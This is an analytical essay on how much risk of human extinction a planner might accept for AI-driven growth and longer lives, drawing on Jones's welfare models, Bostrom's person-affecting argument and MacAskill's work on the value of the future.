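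The trades people make between money and safety fit a gamma between a little below 1 and about 1.5 better than they fit a gamma of 2. Welfare has a ceiling only if gamma is above 1, so this test can't establish whether one exists. It does suggest that any ceiling is higher than a gamma of 2 implies. Unlimited wealth would add a third to the average American's welfare if gamma were 1.5, compared with only a sixth if it were 2.

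A single elasticity also fails across a very wide range of incomes. American regulators typically assume that the value of a life rises by 0.4% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income over time. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, accept that substantial research supports this range but argue that it appears nonsensical for much poorer populations. Viscusi and Masterman calculate that, with an elasticity of 0.52, the average life in a low-income country would be worth $931,000, or about 1,500 years of local income, compared with 172 years of income for an American. With an elasticity of 2, it would be worth about $1,000, less than two years of local income.

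A low elasticity can't be extrapolated to much higher consumption either. If the elasticity were 0.5, the value of a year of life would fall from six years' consumption to three when consumption quadrupled, and to one after a 36-fold rise. It can't fall any further, because a person who loses a year of life also loses that year's consumption. The elasticity would therefore have to rise before people became 36 times richer, and no study of current workers could show how it would change after that.

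### Beyond the data

The richest country in Viscusi and Masterman's sample had an income of about $85,000 per person. Consumption of a hundred times today's American average would be $4 million a year, and a thousand times would be $40 million. A few people already live on that much, but they don't take dangerous jobs for extra pay. Even if they did, they would be choosing among today's goods, and a world in which everyone was that rich would presumably offer different ones.

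Measuring gamma perfectly at every income ever observed still wouldn't settle whether welfare has a ceiling. Take the curve log(log c), where c is consumption as a multiple of some subsistence level. Its curvature at any point is

1 + 1/log c

which is 1.26 at 50 times subsistence and 1.07 at a million times. An economist who measured it at any income would find a gamma above 1 and, using the CRRA formula, would conclude that welfare has a ceiling. In fact it has none, because the curve rises forever, though extremely slowly.

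Whether a ceiling exists may also matter less than it seems. Two invented curves can illustrate this. On both, today's welfare is 6 and a life-year is worth six years' consumption. On the first, gamma is 2 until people are ten times richer and 1 after that. The second swaps the two values of gamma.

| Consumption (US average today = 1) | Gamma 2, then 1 | Gamma 1, then 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
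| 10 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 9.3 |

The first curve is unbounded, but it doesn't overtake the second, bounded curve until people are about 270 billion times richer than today. At any income people could plausibly reach, a planner with bounded welfare would accept more risk than one with unbounded welfare. A decision about AI depends on how much better the best attainable life would be than life today, and the first few doublings of income may matter more than how welfare behaves as income approaches infinity.

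### Could life keep getting better?

People who doubt that there is a ceiling can point to surveys of wellbeing. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth asked more than 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments of the day. Their answers improved roughly in line with the logarithm of income, with no sign of levelling off among high earners. Log utility, which has no ceiling, would produce this pattern. In *The marginal utility of income* (2008), Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell fitted a curve to surveys from many countries and got a gamma of about 1.26. The two results look alike on a graph of ordinary incomes, but a gamma of 1.26 caps welfare at 9.8, compared with 6 today.

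Survey answers can't keep rising with income, because the scale has a maximum. If the average answer is 7 out of 10 and each doubling of income adds 0.3, everyone reaches 10 after ten doublings. They might then be as happy as anyone can be, or they might start using the scale differently. Part of the benefit of a high income may also come from having more than other people, and that part would disappear if AI made everyone richer together.

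A more theoretical argument against a ceiling is that growth brings new kinds of goods as well as larger amounts of old ones. Suppose each kind of good can add at most one unit to a year's welfare. With ten kinds, welfare can't exceed ten units however much a person buys. But if growth keeps producing new kinds worth having, the limit keeps rising. A medieval king couldn't have bought recorded music or a flight across the Atlantic, so a curve fitted to his spending wouldn't have included their value.

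The strongest reason to expect satiation is that people have limited time and attention. Someone who already spends their 24 hours a day well can improve them only so much, and a thousand new kinds of entertainment are of little use to a person who has time for five. This argument doesn't depend on any estimate of gamma.

Technology might raise that limit by changing the mind. A person who could think faster, remember more or feel a wider range of emotions might get much more out of a day. But data on present-day workers would then be irrelevant, and a planner would have to decide whether such a being was the same person with a better life or a different person. Longer lives and larger populations could also raise total welfare above the limit for a single year of life, even if no year got better.

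Jones seems to expect satiation fairly soon. He told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity" because everyone would become as rich as Bill Gates. The comparison illustrates satiation but isn't evidence for it. Even at 10% growth, consumption would take almost 120 years to rise from $40,000 to $3 billion a year, about what a $100 billion fortune yields at 3%. Jones's own results also support his remark only when the ceiling on welfare is low. At a gamma of 1.01, which implies a high ceiling, his planner would accept far more risk for a singularity than for 10% growth.

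### Is an unappealing conclusion an argument?

Jones finds it unappealing that a planner with a gamma of 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Economists usually prefer values above 1, but this only weakly supports him, since they mostly chose those values to fit saving and share prices at ordinary incomes. His reaction deserves more attention than their preference, because philosophers often reject a premise that leads to a conclusion they can't accept.

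The argument is that log utility must be wrong because it implies that a 99.9% risk of extinction would be acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption, and no such risk is acceptable. This follows if the rest of the model is right, but someone who also finds the risk unacceptable could blame another assumption. Infinite consumption may be impossible, in which case the choice would never arise. Multiplying welfare by probability may be the wrong way to treat extinction. Or the planner may undervalue humanity's survival by counting it only as the sum of individual lives.

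The reaction also doesn't favor a ceiling in particular as the solution. When gamma is 1.01, welfare has a ceiling, but the planner still accepts a 93.4% risk. When gamma is 1 and income can rise at most a thousandfold, the planner accepts a 53% risk. People who dislike the original answer will probably dislike these too. To avoid all of them, they have to assume that the best possible life is only slightly better than an ordinary American life today, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

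So the remark is mainly a choice of premise. That isn't a reason to dismiss it, because a planner has to start from some judgement about how much survival matters, and horror at a 93% risk of extinction may be more reliable than any formula for the welfare of billionaires. But it is evidence about what people are willing to risk, not about how good life could become. A planner who relies on it should present it as a value judgement rather than something economists have measured.

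### Why rich and poor might disagree

Even people who agree about gamma and the danger of AI may want different things, because they start from different incomes. The table uses Jones's welfare curves to show the highest risk of extinction each person would accept for an AI that would immediately and permanently multiply everyone's consumption by ten, with no other growth.

| Consumption per year | Gamma = 1 | Gamma = 2 |
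|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 33% | 55% |
| $40,000 | 28% | 13% |
| $400,000 | 22% | 1.3% |

With log utility, the three people differ only moderately in the risk they would accept. With gamma at 2, the poorest would accept a risk about 40 times as high as the richest would. If the actual risk were 10%, the first two would vote to go ahead and the third would vote against, and none of them would be mistaken.

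This prediction depends on the same elasticity as before. For a small gain, the acceptable risk is the percentage gain divided by v, and v rises with income only if the elasticity is above 1. At 1, rich and poor would accept the same risk for the same percentage gain. At 0.6, the middle of Viscusi and Masterman's American range, richer people would accept more risk. Someone with four times the average consumption would value a year of life at about 3.4 years' consumption and accept a 0.29% risk of death for a 1% rise in consumption, while the average person would accept only 0.17%. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, note that researchers know less about how people on low incomes value such risks. The claim that the world's poor would favour the gamble therefore relies more on a formula than on what poor people have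 chosen.

The table also assumes that everyone's consumption rises by the same factor. If AI replaced most workers and its owners kept the proceeds, poor people would still face the risk of extinction but wouldn't share in the wealth. At a gamma of 2, a person on $10,000 a year whose consumption rose by only 10% would accept a risk of 11% instead of 55%, and one who ended up poorer would accept no risk.

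Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and they think these people's public lives suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. These people are also rich, so if gamma were 2 for everyone, they should be the most cautious, since more money could hardly improve their lives. They may instead have a lower gamma or think the danger is small. They may also want things that the formula leaves out, such as power or a place in history, or fear that a rival will go ahead if they don't.

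## Do cures and longer lives change the answer?

People who are already close to the ceiling on welfare gain little from more money, but they might gain a great deal from living longer. Jones points out that an AI that could raise growth to 10% a year would probably also find cures for cancer and heart disease. Once he allows for this, the extinction risk his planner would accept rises from a few percent to more than 25%, even when gamma is 2 or 3.

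### Why extra years escape the ceiling

With gamma at 2, unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, while a second year at today's American average would bring the total to 12. The ceiling limits the value of each year, but the planner adds the years together, so an extra year keeps its full value however rich people are. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. Someone who dies of cancer and someone who dies in an extinction both lose the rest of their lives, so the planner can compare the two risks without converting either into money.

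Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The planner's effective discount rate, r, includes the death rate, so it falls from 2% to 1.5%. With gamma at 2 and growth at 10%, total welfare is then

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458

Without AI it is 325, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. The first and last columns below are Jones's results. The middle column uses his formula for an AI that halves the death rate but leaves growth at 2%.

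| Gamma | Growth of 10% only | Half the death rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

Longer lives justify a risk of catastrophe of about 25%, whatever the value of gamma. Lowering r from 2% to 1.5% makes a steady stream of welfare worth a third more, and a planner would accept up to a 25% chance of losing all of it to get that increase. Wealth adds little to the acceptable risk when welfare has a low ceiling. At a gamma of 2, replacing 10% growth with an immediate singularity raises the cutoff only from 29.0% to 30.4%.

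But the benefit arrives slowly. Someone who accepts a 29% risk of immediate death in exchange for halving their yearly death rate is less likely to be alive at any date in the next 68 years than someone who refuses. Much of the gain therefore goes to people who aren't born yet, whom Jones's planner also counts. Fewer deaths also lead to more of these future people, because the model keeps the birth rate constant.

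### A choice for people already alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) leaves those later people out. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. He asks whether these people can expect to live longer with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or without it.

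Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease might live several more months without an operation, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because refusing to play roulette keeps a person safe, whereas some 170,000 people already die every day and those who refuse superintelligence will still grow old and die.

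His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. It uses the same inequality as before, with welfare measured in years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age of a little over 30. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. With δ as the chance that everyone dies at launch, going ahead raises life expectancy if

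(1 − δ) · 1,400 > 40, so δ < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the condition is

(1 − δ) · 60 > 40, so δ < 1 − 40/60 = 33%

Gamma doesn't appear in either line, because the model gives no value to extra consumption. Bostrom can add that value by counting each later year as better than a present one. If later years are twice as good, the cutoffs rise to 98.6% and 67%.

### Discounting and the value of later years

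A person who cares less about the distant future gains less from centuries of extra life. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ for the rate with it, and ρ for the discount rate. Remaining life is then worth 1/(m₀ + ρ) years without superintelligence and 1/(m₁ + ρ) with it, so the cutoff is

1 − (m₁ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ)

At Bostrom's middle discount rate of 3%, the 40 years count as 18 and the 1,400 years as 33, so the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%. The 1,400-year figure, which commenters on the working paper criticized as arbitrary, hardly matters with discounting, because even complete immortality would raise the cutoff only to 45%.

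Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. To allow for this, he raises discounted years to a power below 1. Studies in health economics typically put that power between 0.65 and 0.85, and his middle value is 0.74. The table shows the cutoffs for launching now instead of never, calculated from his formulas with that middle value.

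| Discount rate | 1,400 years, equal value | 1,400 years, falling value | 60 years, equal value | 60 years, falling value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 93% | 33% | 26% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% | 21% | 16% |
| 3% | 44% | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| 5% | 32% | 25% | 11% | 8% |

The range is wide, but every figure is well above Jones's 4.9% for growth without longer lives at a gamma of 2. Discounting lowers the cutoff for 1,400 years much more than the falling value of extra years does, partly because a power of 0.74 implies a fairly high tolerance for the risk of death. Someone with this preference would turn down the coin flip but would still accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining life.

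The evidence behind the 0.74 also comes from choices about ordinary lifespans. It can't show how much a person would value their nine-hundredth year, just as wages can't show what a billionfold income is worth. A power curve has no ceiling, so extra years can raise welfare without limit. Bostrom also tries an exponential curve with a ceiling. With his setting and no discounting, 40 years of life are worth 15% of the maximum, so even an endless life would justify a risk of at most 85%.

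A much lower ceiling would change the result more. Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, a healthy 30-year-old would have little reason to gamble for 1,400 years unless those years were also much better than present ones. Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value their lives more than outsiders assume, but the patients were choosing between months, so their answers are weak evidence of how much people would value extra centuries.

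### Would AI deliver the extra years?

Both Jones and Bostrom treat the yearly risk of death as constant throughout life. In reality, it doubles about every eight years in adulthood, a pattern demographers call Gompertz's law. Halving the risk at every age would therefore give adults the death rates of people about eight years younger. A person with 40 years left would gain about 7.6 years, and the undiscounted cutoff would be 16%. If the risk were constant, halving it would double the 40 years to 80, and the cutoff would be 50%.

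Even very successful medicine hits this limit. Cutting the death rate at every age to a thousandth of its present level would add only about 79 years to life expectancy. By the usual estimates, ending all deaths from cancer would add only about three years in America, because most of the people saved would soon die of something else. Three extra years would justify a 7% risk. To reach 1,400 years, AI would have to stop the risk of death from rising with age, which means halting ageing. Jones's 200-year life expectancy would also require much slower ageing, not just a halving of today's death rates.

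The evidence on AI in medicine so far concerns single drugs. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of drug candidates discovered with AI had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's past average. About 40% succeeded in the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That was close to the average, though the sample was small. AI seemed better at designing safe molecules than at identifying which biological processes to target.

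One of the more encouraging results came in 2025 from a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients split among four groups and tested a treatment for one disease, so it is very weak evidence about ageing.

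Trials also take time, especially for treatments meant to add decades of life. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world. In his simplest model, though, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. If the medicine came ten years later, the undiscounted cutoff would fall only from 97% to 96%. With 3% discounting, a ten-year delay would lower the cutoff from 44% to 31%, and a 20-year delay would lower it to 21%. A superintelligence might predict a drug's effects well enough to shorten the trials, but nobody can yet say by how much.

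The average also doesn't show who gets the treatment. Suppose that only one survivor in a hundred received the 1,400 years and the rest lived as long as before. Average life expectancy would still rise from 40 years to about 54, enough for a cutoff of 25%, but 99 of every hundred survivors would have risked their lives without gaining any extra years. Treatments usually get cheaper over time, and a very rich society could afford to give them to everyone, but neither model explains why it would.

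The surgery analogy depends on the patient having no other cure. Let p be the chance that medicine without superintelligence also gives people alive today 1,400 years of life. The undiscounted cutoff is then roughly 1 − p (78% if p is 20%, and 49% if p is 50%). Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough from ordinary research or more specialised AI would favour a much later launch. He doesn't estimate how likely one is, which several commenters saw as a serious gap.

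Recent history suggests that p is low if medicine carries on as before. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in some of the world's longest-lived populations and found that life expectancy had risen more slowly than in earlier decades. They concluded that very long lives were implausible in this century unless science could slow ageing. That supports Bostrom's starting figure of 40 years, but shows how far medicine is from 1,400 years. If AI does make it possible to slow ageing, a specialised system might be enough to find out how.

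### Whose operation is it?

A heart patient can normally decide whether to risk surgery, but launching superintelligence would expose everyone to its risk at once, including people who would choose differently. If it offered 1,400 years of life and people discounted future years at 3%, someone with ten years left would accept a 76% risk, while someone with 60 years left would accept 34%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. He adds that a policy giving priority to the worst-off would therefore favour launching sooner.

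The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Häggström thinks is probably too strict, so he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that many people share the preferences in the model. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, wouldn't name even 1% and would think the question absurd. Häggström is guessing, but Bostrom's figures don't come from asking people about such a gamble either.

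People also care about more than their own survival. Bostrom accepts that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren. He argues that this roughly cancels out, because young people also have parents and grandparents who have little time left. His argument covers affection among people alive now, but not their wish for humanity to continue after them. Häggström says he has this wish, which the person-affecting view leaves out.

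Häggström's larger worry is that politicians and AI companies will treat the paper as a guide to policy. He thinks Bostrom can always answer critics by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In reply to commenters, he said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. He added that governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. His critics answered that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring whether they exist at all.

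Philosophers routinely work out what a moral view implies, and a reader who gives the view only partial weight can still use the results. But that reader can't simply multiply the cutoff by that weight, because if a planner also gives some weight to humanity's future, and that future is vast, concern for it may dominate the calculation.

### Is extinction worse than the deaths it causes?

One commenter tested the model with a different offer, in which launching superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the survivors could expect 344 billion years of life in total, compared with 328 billion for everybody without a launch, so launching is better under the model. Bostrom confirms in a footnote that the model's risk can stand for the expected share of people who die. Most people would find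 this deal horrifying, but a 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about what comes later, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, given its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He also argued that killing people by lottery might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives even if everyone had faced the same odds. These replies answer the charge that he recommends the gamble, but his more elaborate models, like Jones's, still treat extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths, which is what the commenter objected to.

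The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that equivalence. He compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. *Psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, 2018) explains that Parfit expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, because they would think of the victims. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, since only the second destroys humanity's whole future.

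Parfit seems to have been right about most people. In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put similar comparisons to 2,507 people from the British and American public and British universities. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but they didn't generally think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left a few survivors. In the British public sample, fewer than a quarter thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when the researchers told them that the survivors would build a far better world.

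This gives some support to adding up individual deaths, at least as a description of people's first reactions. But the participants judged how bad certain disasters would be and didn't have to choose between a disaster for some and a smaller chance of disaster for all. Their answers also changed a lot when the question drew attention to the future, so their first reactions may reflect what they happened to be thinking about.

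To see how much this matters, suppose that a planner considers extinction k times as bad as the sum of the deaths it causes. If W₀ is welfare without AI and G is the gain if AI goes well, the cutoff becomes

G / (G + k · W₀)

| How bad extinction is, relative to the deaths alone (k) | Jones, gamma = 2, with longer lives | Bostrom, no discounting | Bostrom, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 97% | 44% |
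| 10 | 3.9% | 77% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 25% | 0.8% |

If a planner thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths alone, that planner would accept less risk in Jones's model, even with longer lives, than Jones's original planner would accept without them. Bostrom's undiscounted figure is harder to lower because each survivor gains so much, 1,400 years.

Some writers argue against any such multiplier. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the idea that risks to human existence carry extraordinary moral weight, and traces it to Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. If these critics are right, k stays close to 1, and policymakers can weigh AI with the same tools they use for medicine or housing.

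The British results suggest that people's choice of k depends on what they expect from AI. Participants were most likely to consider extinction uniquely bad when humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future. People who want to take the risk because AI could create such a future may therefore have the most reason to use a high k, unless they care only about the part of that future they will live to see.

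## Does the answer change when future people count?

If future people count, their possible gains from AI count as well as their possible losses from extinction. Treating extinction as k times as bad as the deaths it causes increases the loss but leaves AI's benefits unchanged. That would be fair if people born later could lose from extinction but couldn't gain from AI.

A ceiling on each person's welfare doesn't limit the total. With gamma at 2, no year of life can be worth more than 7, but twice as many people over a history twice as long would still have four times as much welfare. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and always holds 10 billion people. That makes 10 billion billion years of life, about 30 million times the number that people alive today can expect to live.

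### The same future on both sides

A loss that large does not by itself rule out taking any risk. The cutoff is 1 − W₀/E[W₁], and a vast future enters both W₀ and W₁, so if both are a million times larger than we thought, the cutoff stays the same. It depends on the proportion by which AI would improve the total. Some invented cases show this, where V is the value of a good future that lasts a billion years.

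- **AI brings the future forward by 100 years.** Without AI, humanity would reach the same standard of life a century later. Even if the century of waiting were worth nothing, it would be only 100 years out of a billion, so the cutoff is 1 in 10 million.
- **AI removes another danger.** Without AI, humanity has a probability q of dying out early for some other reason, so W₀ is (1 − q) · V. With AI that danger disappears and W₁ is V. The cutoff is q.
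- **AI doubles the value of the future.** W₁ is twice W₀, so the cutoff is one half.

The length of the future matters only when AI saves a fixed number of years. If civilisation would last 1,000 years, a 100-year head start would be a tenth of the total and justify a 10% risk. People who expect a short future therefore have more reason to hurry.

If welfare has a ceiling, faster growth is mostly like the head start, because its main benefit is reaching that ceiling sooner. A planner who gives all generations equal weight and expects a long future should therefore accept almost no risk of extinction for growth alone. To justify a large risk, AI would have to make a lasting difference, such as making civilisation safer or permanently larger or better.

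### Ten million years of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) compared speed with safety on a much larger scale. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars and that 10 billion people could live around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling it loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

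Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though this argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million. The number of lives lost each second doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally.

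The exchange rate assumes that humanity is safe while it waits. If other dangers brought a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, ten years of waiting would cancel the one-percentage-point reduction in risk. Bostrom also saw that the conclusion changes if only existing people count, a case he worked out in his later paper on superintelligence.

### When patience favours the gamble

Jones tested how his results change when the planner cares more about the future. The table gives the extinction cutoffs for an immediate singularity when gamma is 2.

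| Effect on lifespans | Ordinary discounting | Low discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Death rate halved | 30.4% | 91.2% |

In the first row, the head-start logic applies, so the cutoff approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. The second row shows the opposite pattern because longer lives change the size of the future population.

In the low-discounting case, the effective discount rate, which combines impatience with birth and death rates, is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% if AI halves the death rate. The lower rate raises the value of a constant stream of welfare elevenfold, from 182 years' worth (1/0.0055) to 2,000 (1/0.0005). A planner would accept a risk of up to 91% (1 − 1/11) for that gain. Infinite wealth would raise this limit by only a fraction of a percentage point.

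If the planner has no impatience, the figures describe a population with a birth rate of 0.45% and a death rate of 1%, which shrinks by 0.55% a year. Halving the death rate slows the decline to 0.05% a year, and most of the extra welfare belongs to people who would otherwise never have been born.

Jones anticipates the objection that this result depends on population growth, and offers a second example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans eventually doubles the number alive at any time. Without discounting, the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. Longer lives can therefore justify a large risk without permanently changing population growth, but the cutoff is still far below 91%.

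The effect disappears under a third assumption, that land or other resources keep the population at 10 billion. Longer lives would then mean fewer births. Ten billion people live 10 billion years of life each year, whether they die at 100 or at 200. A planner who adds up years of life without discounting would therefore accept no risk for longer lives, unless the years got better. The cutoff for the same medical breakthrough can thus range from zero to 91%, depending on how many children people have.

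### Is the value of the future itself heavy-tailed?

So far, V has been a single number, but some futures in which humanity survives may be far better than others. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives this century multiplied by the value of the future if it does. This product is the (1 − δ) · W₁ in the cutoff rule, with W₁ measured as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

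In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) multiplies an 80% chance of survival by a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, figures he describes as close to his views. The product is 8%. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising the future's quality from just 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk.

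In an invented example, one way of developing AI carries a 5% risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, leads to a future worth 10% of the best possible future. Another carries a 20% risk but leads to a future worth 12.5%. Their expected values are 9.5% and 10%, so a planner who accepts MacAskill's scale should choose the more dangerous one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a rich and peaceful future could be worth little, because value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. One serious failure would then make the total value low. For example, a society might be rich and free but treat conscious digital minds as property. In their simplest model, five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average product is about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand reaches 0.48. This distribution is very uneven,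 but its upper tail isn't heavy in the strict sense, because the product can't exceed 1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument for a heavy tail concerns how a civilisation uses its resources. They estimate that humanity's descendants could reach 20 billion galaxies, so if value rises in proportion to resources, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. They also think the best uses of a given amount of matter and energy may be far better than typical ones, just as a few people have far more wealth than the rest and a few scientific papers have far more citations. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though this is only weak evidence about what other kinds of minds could experience. Citing Weitzman, they add that being unsure whether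 the tail is heavy is enough to make the forecast heavy-tailed. But as with economic growth, nobody has observed the extreme outcomes on which the argument depends.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define their scale of value with gambles. A future is worth 10% of the best one if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction. Rating an ordinary good future at only 10% therefore implies that exchanging it for that gamble would be no loss. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their view isn't intuitively obvious. They also distinguish how good a gamble is from whether anyone has the right to take it, since imposing large risks on other people may be wrong even when the expected result is better.

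Someone could avoid this conclusion by putting a ceiling on the total value of the future as well as on the value of each life. A hundred billion happy, free people in our solar system might then be close to the best possible outcome, and AI could add little. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. Value would still rise nearly in proportion to humanity's resources, because a very short stretch of a curve is almost straight. A low ceiling on humanity's own contribution avoids this, but they think such views have serious problems. For instance, if good and bad things count separately, a civilisation spread across every reachable star could lose much of its value by devoting one part in 10^22 of its resources to something bad.

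People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, points out that aircraft are common because engineers aim for the very few arrangements of metal that can fly. People might aim for the best futures too, though how much this would help is very uncertain. Forethought notes that MacAskill, in an earlier book, put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. With an 80% chance of survival, a value of 1% would make perfecting the future 396 times as important as removing the risk of extinction, instead of 36 times.

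The value lost in an extinction may also differ from the average value of the future. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that preventing extinction may mostly lead to worlds only slightly better than those that die out, and need not make an astronomically good future much more likely. MacAskill similarly argues that a world in need of rescue is more likely to be badly coordinated, and therefore to have a worse future. If so, multiplying the risk by the average value overstates the loss.

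A heavy upper tail in the value of the future is a reason to do whatever makes the best futures more likely, which isn't necessarily deploying AI. We might need AI to reach distant galaxies, but a hurried deployment could spread poor values across them.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

All the cutoffs so far treat extinction as the worst possible outcome. Some futures could be worse, such as a permanent dictatorship in which most people suffer, or vast numbers of digital minds in constant pain. Writers on the subject call the largest such dangers "s-risks", for risks of astronomical suffering.

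Suppose that AI leads to such a future with probability d, and that this future is z times as bad as the good outcome is good. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is then

1 − W₀/W₁ − (1 + z) · d

If z is 1, each percentage point of risk of lasting misery lowers the acceptable extinction risk by two points, one for the good future lost and one for the suffering. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things should have 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones. At the upper end, where z is 10, each point lowers it by eleven. For an AI that would double the value of the future if all went well, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 50% when there is no risk of lasting misery. A 1% chance of lasting misery lowers that limit to 48% if z is 1 and to 39% if z is 10. If z is 10, a chance of lasting misery of about 4.5% would rule the AI out even if it could never cause extinction.

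The same danger may exist without AI, which would lower W₀ and make deployment more attractive. Extinction might also be less than a total loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill give it a value of zero only if nothing of moral value replaces humanity, so AI successors with good lives would raise its value above zero.

### Would a cautious planner want humanity to survive?

Pettigrew challenges the idea that concern for future people always favours survival, since those people could face lasting misery. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, fund a charity that works for a long and happy future, or fund one that works for a painless end to humanity. He measures value in years of extremely happy life and calls his numbers very speculative.

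| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million |
| Middling | 10^13 | About 99.9% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion |

The charity for a happy future succeeds partly by making the future long, so it also makes a long miserable future slightly more likely. Expected value still favours this charity, because it adds three times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one, and the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad.

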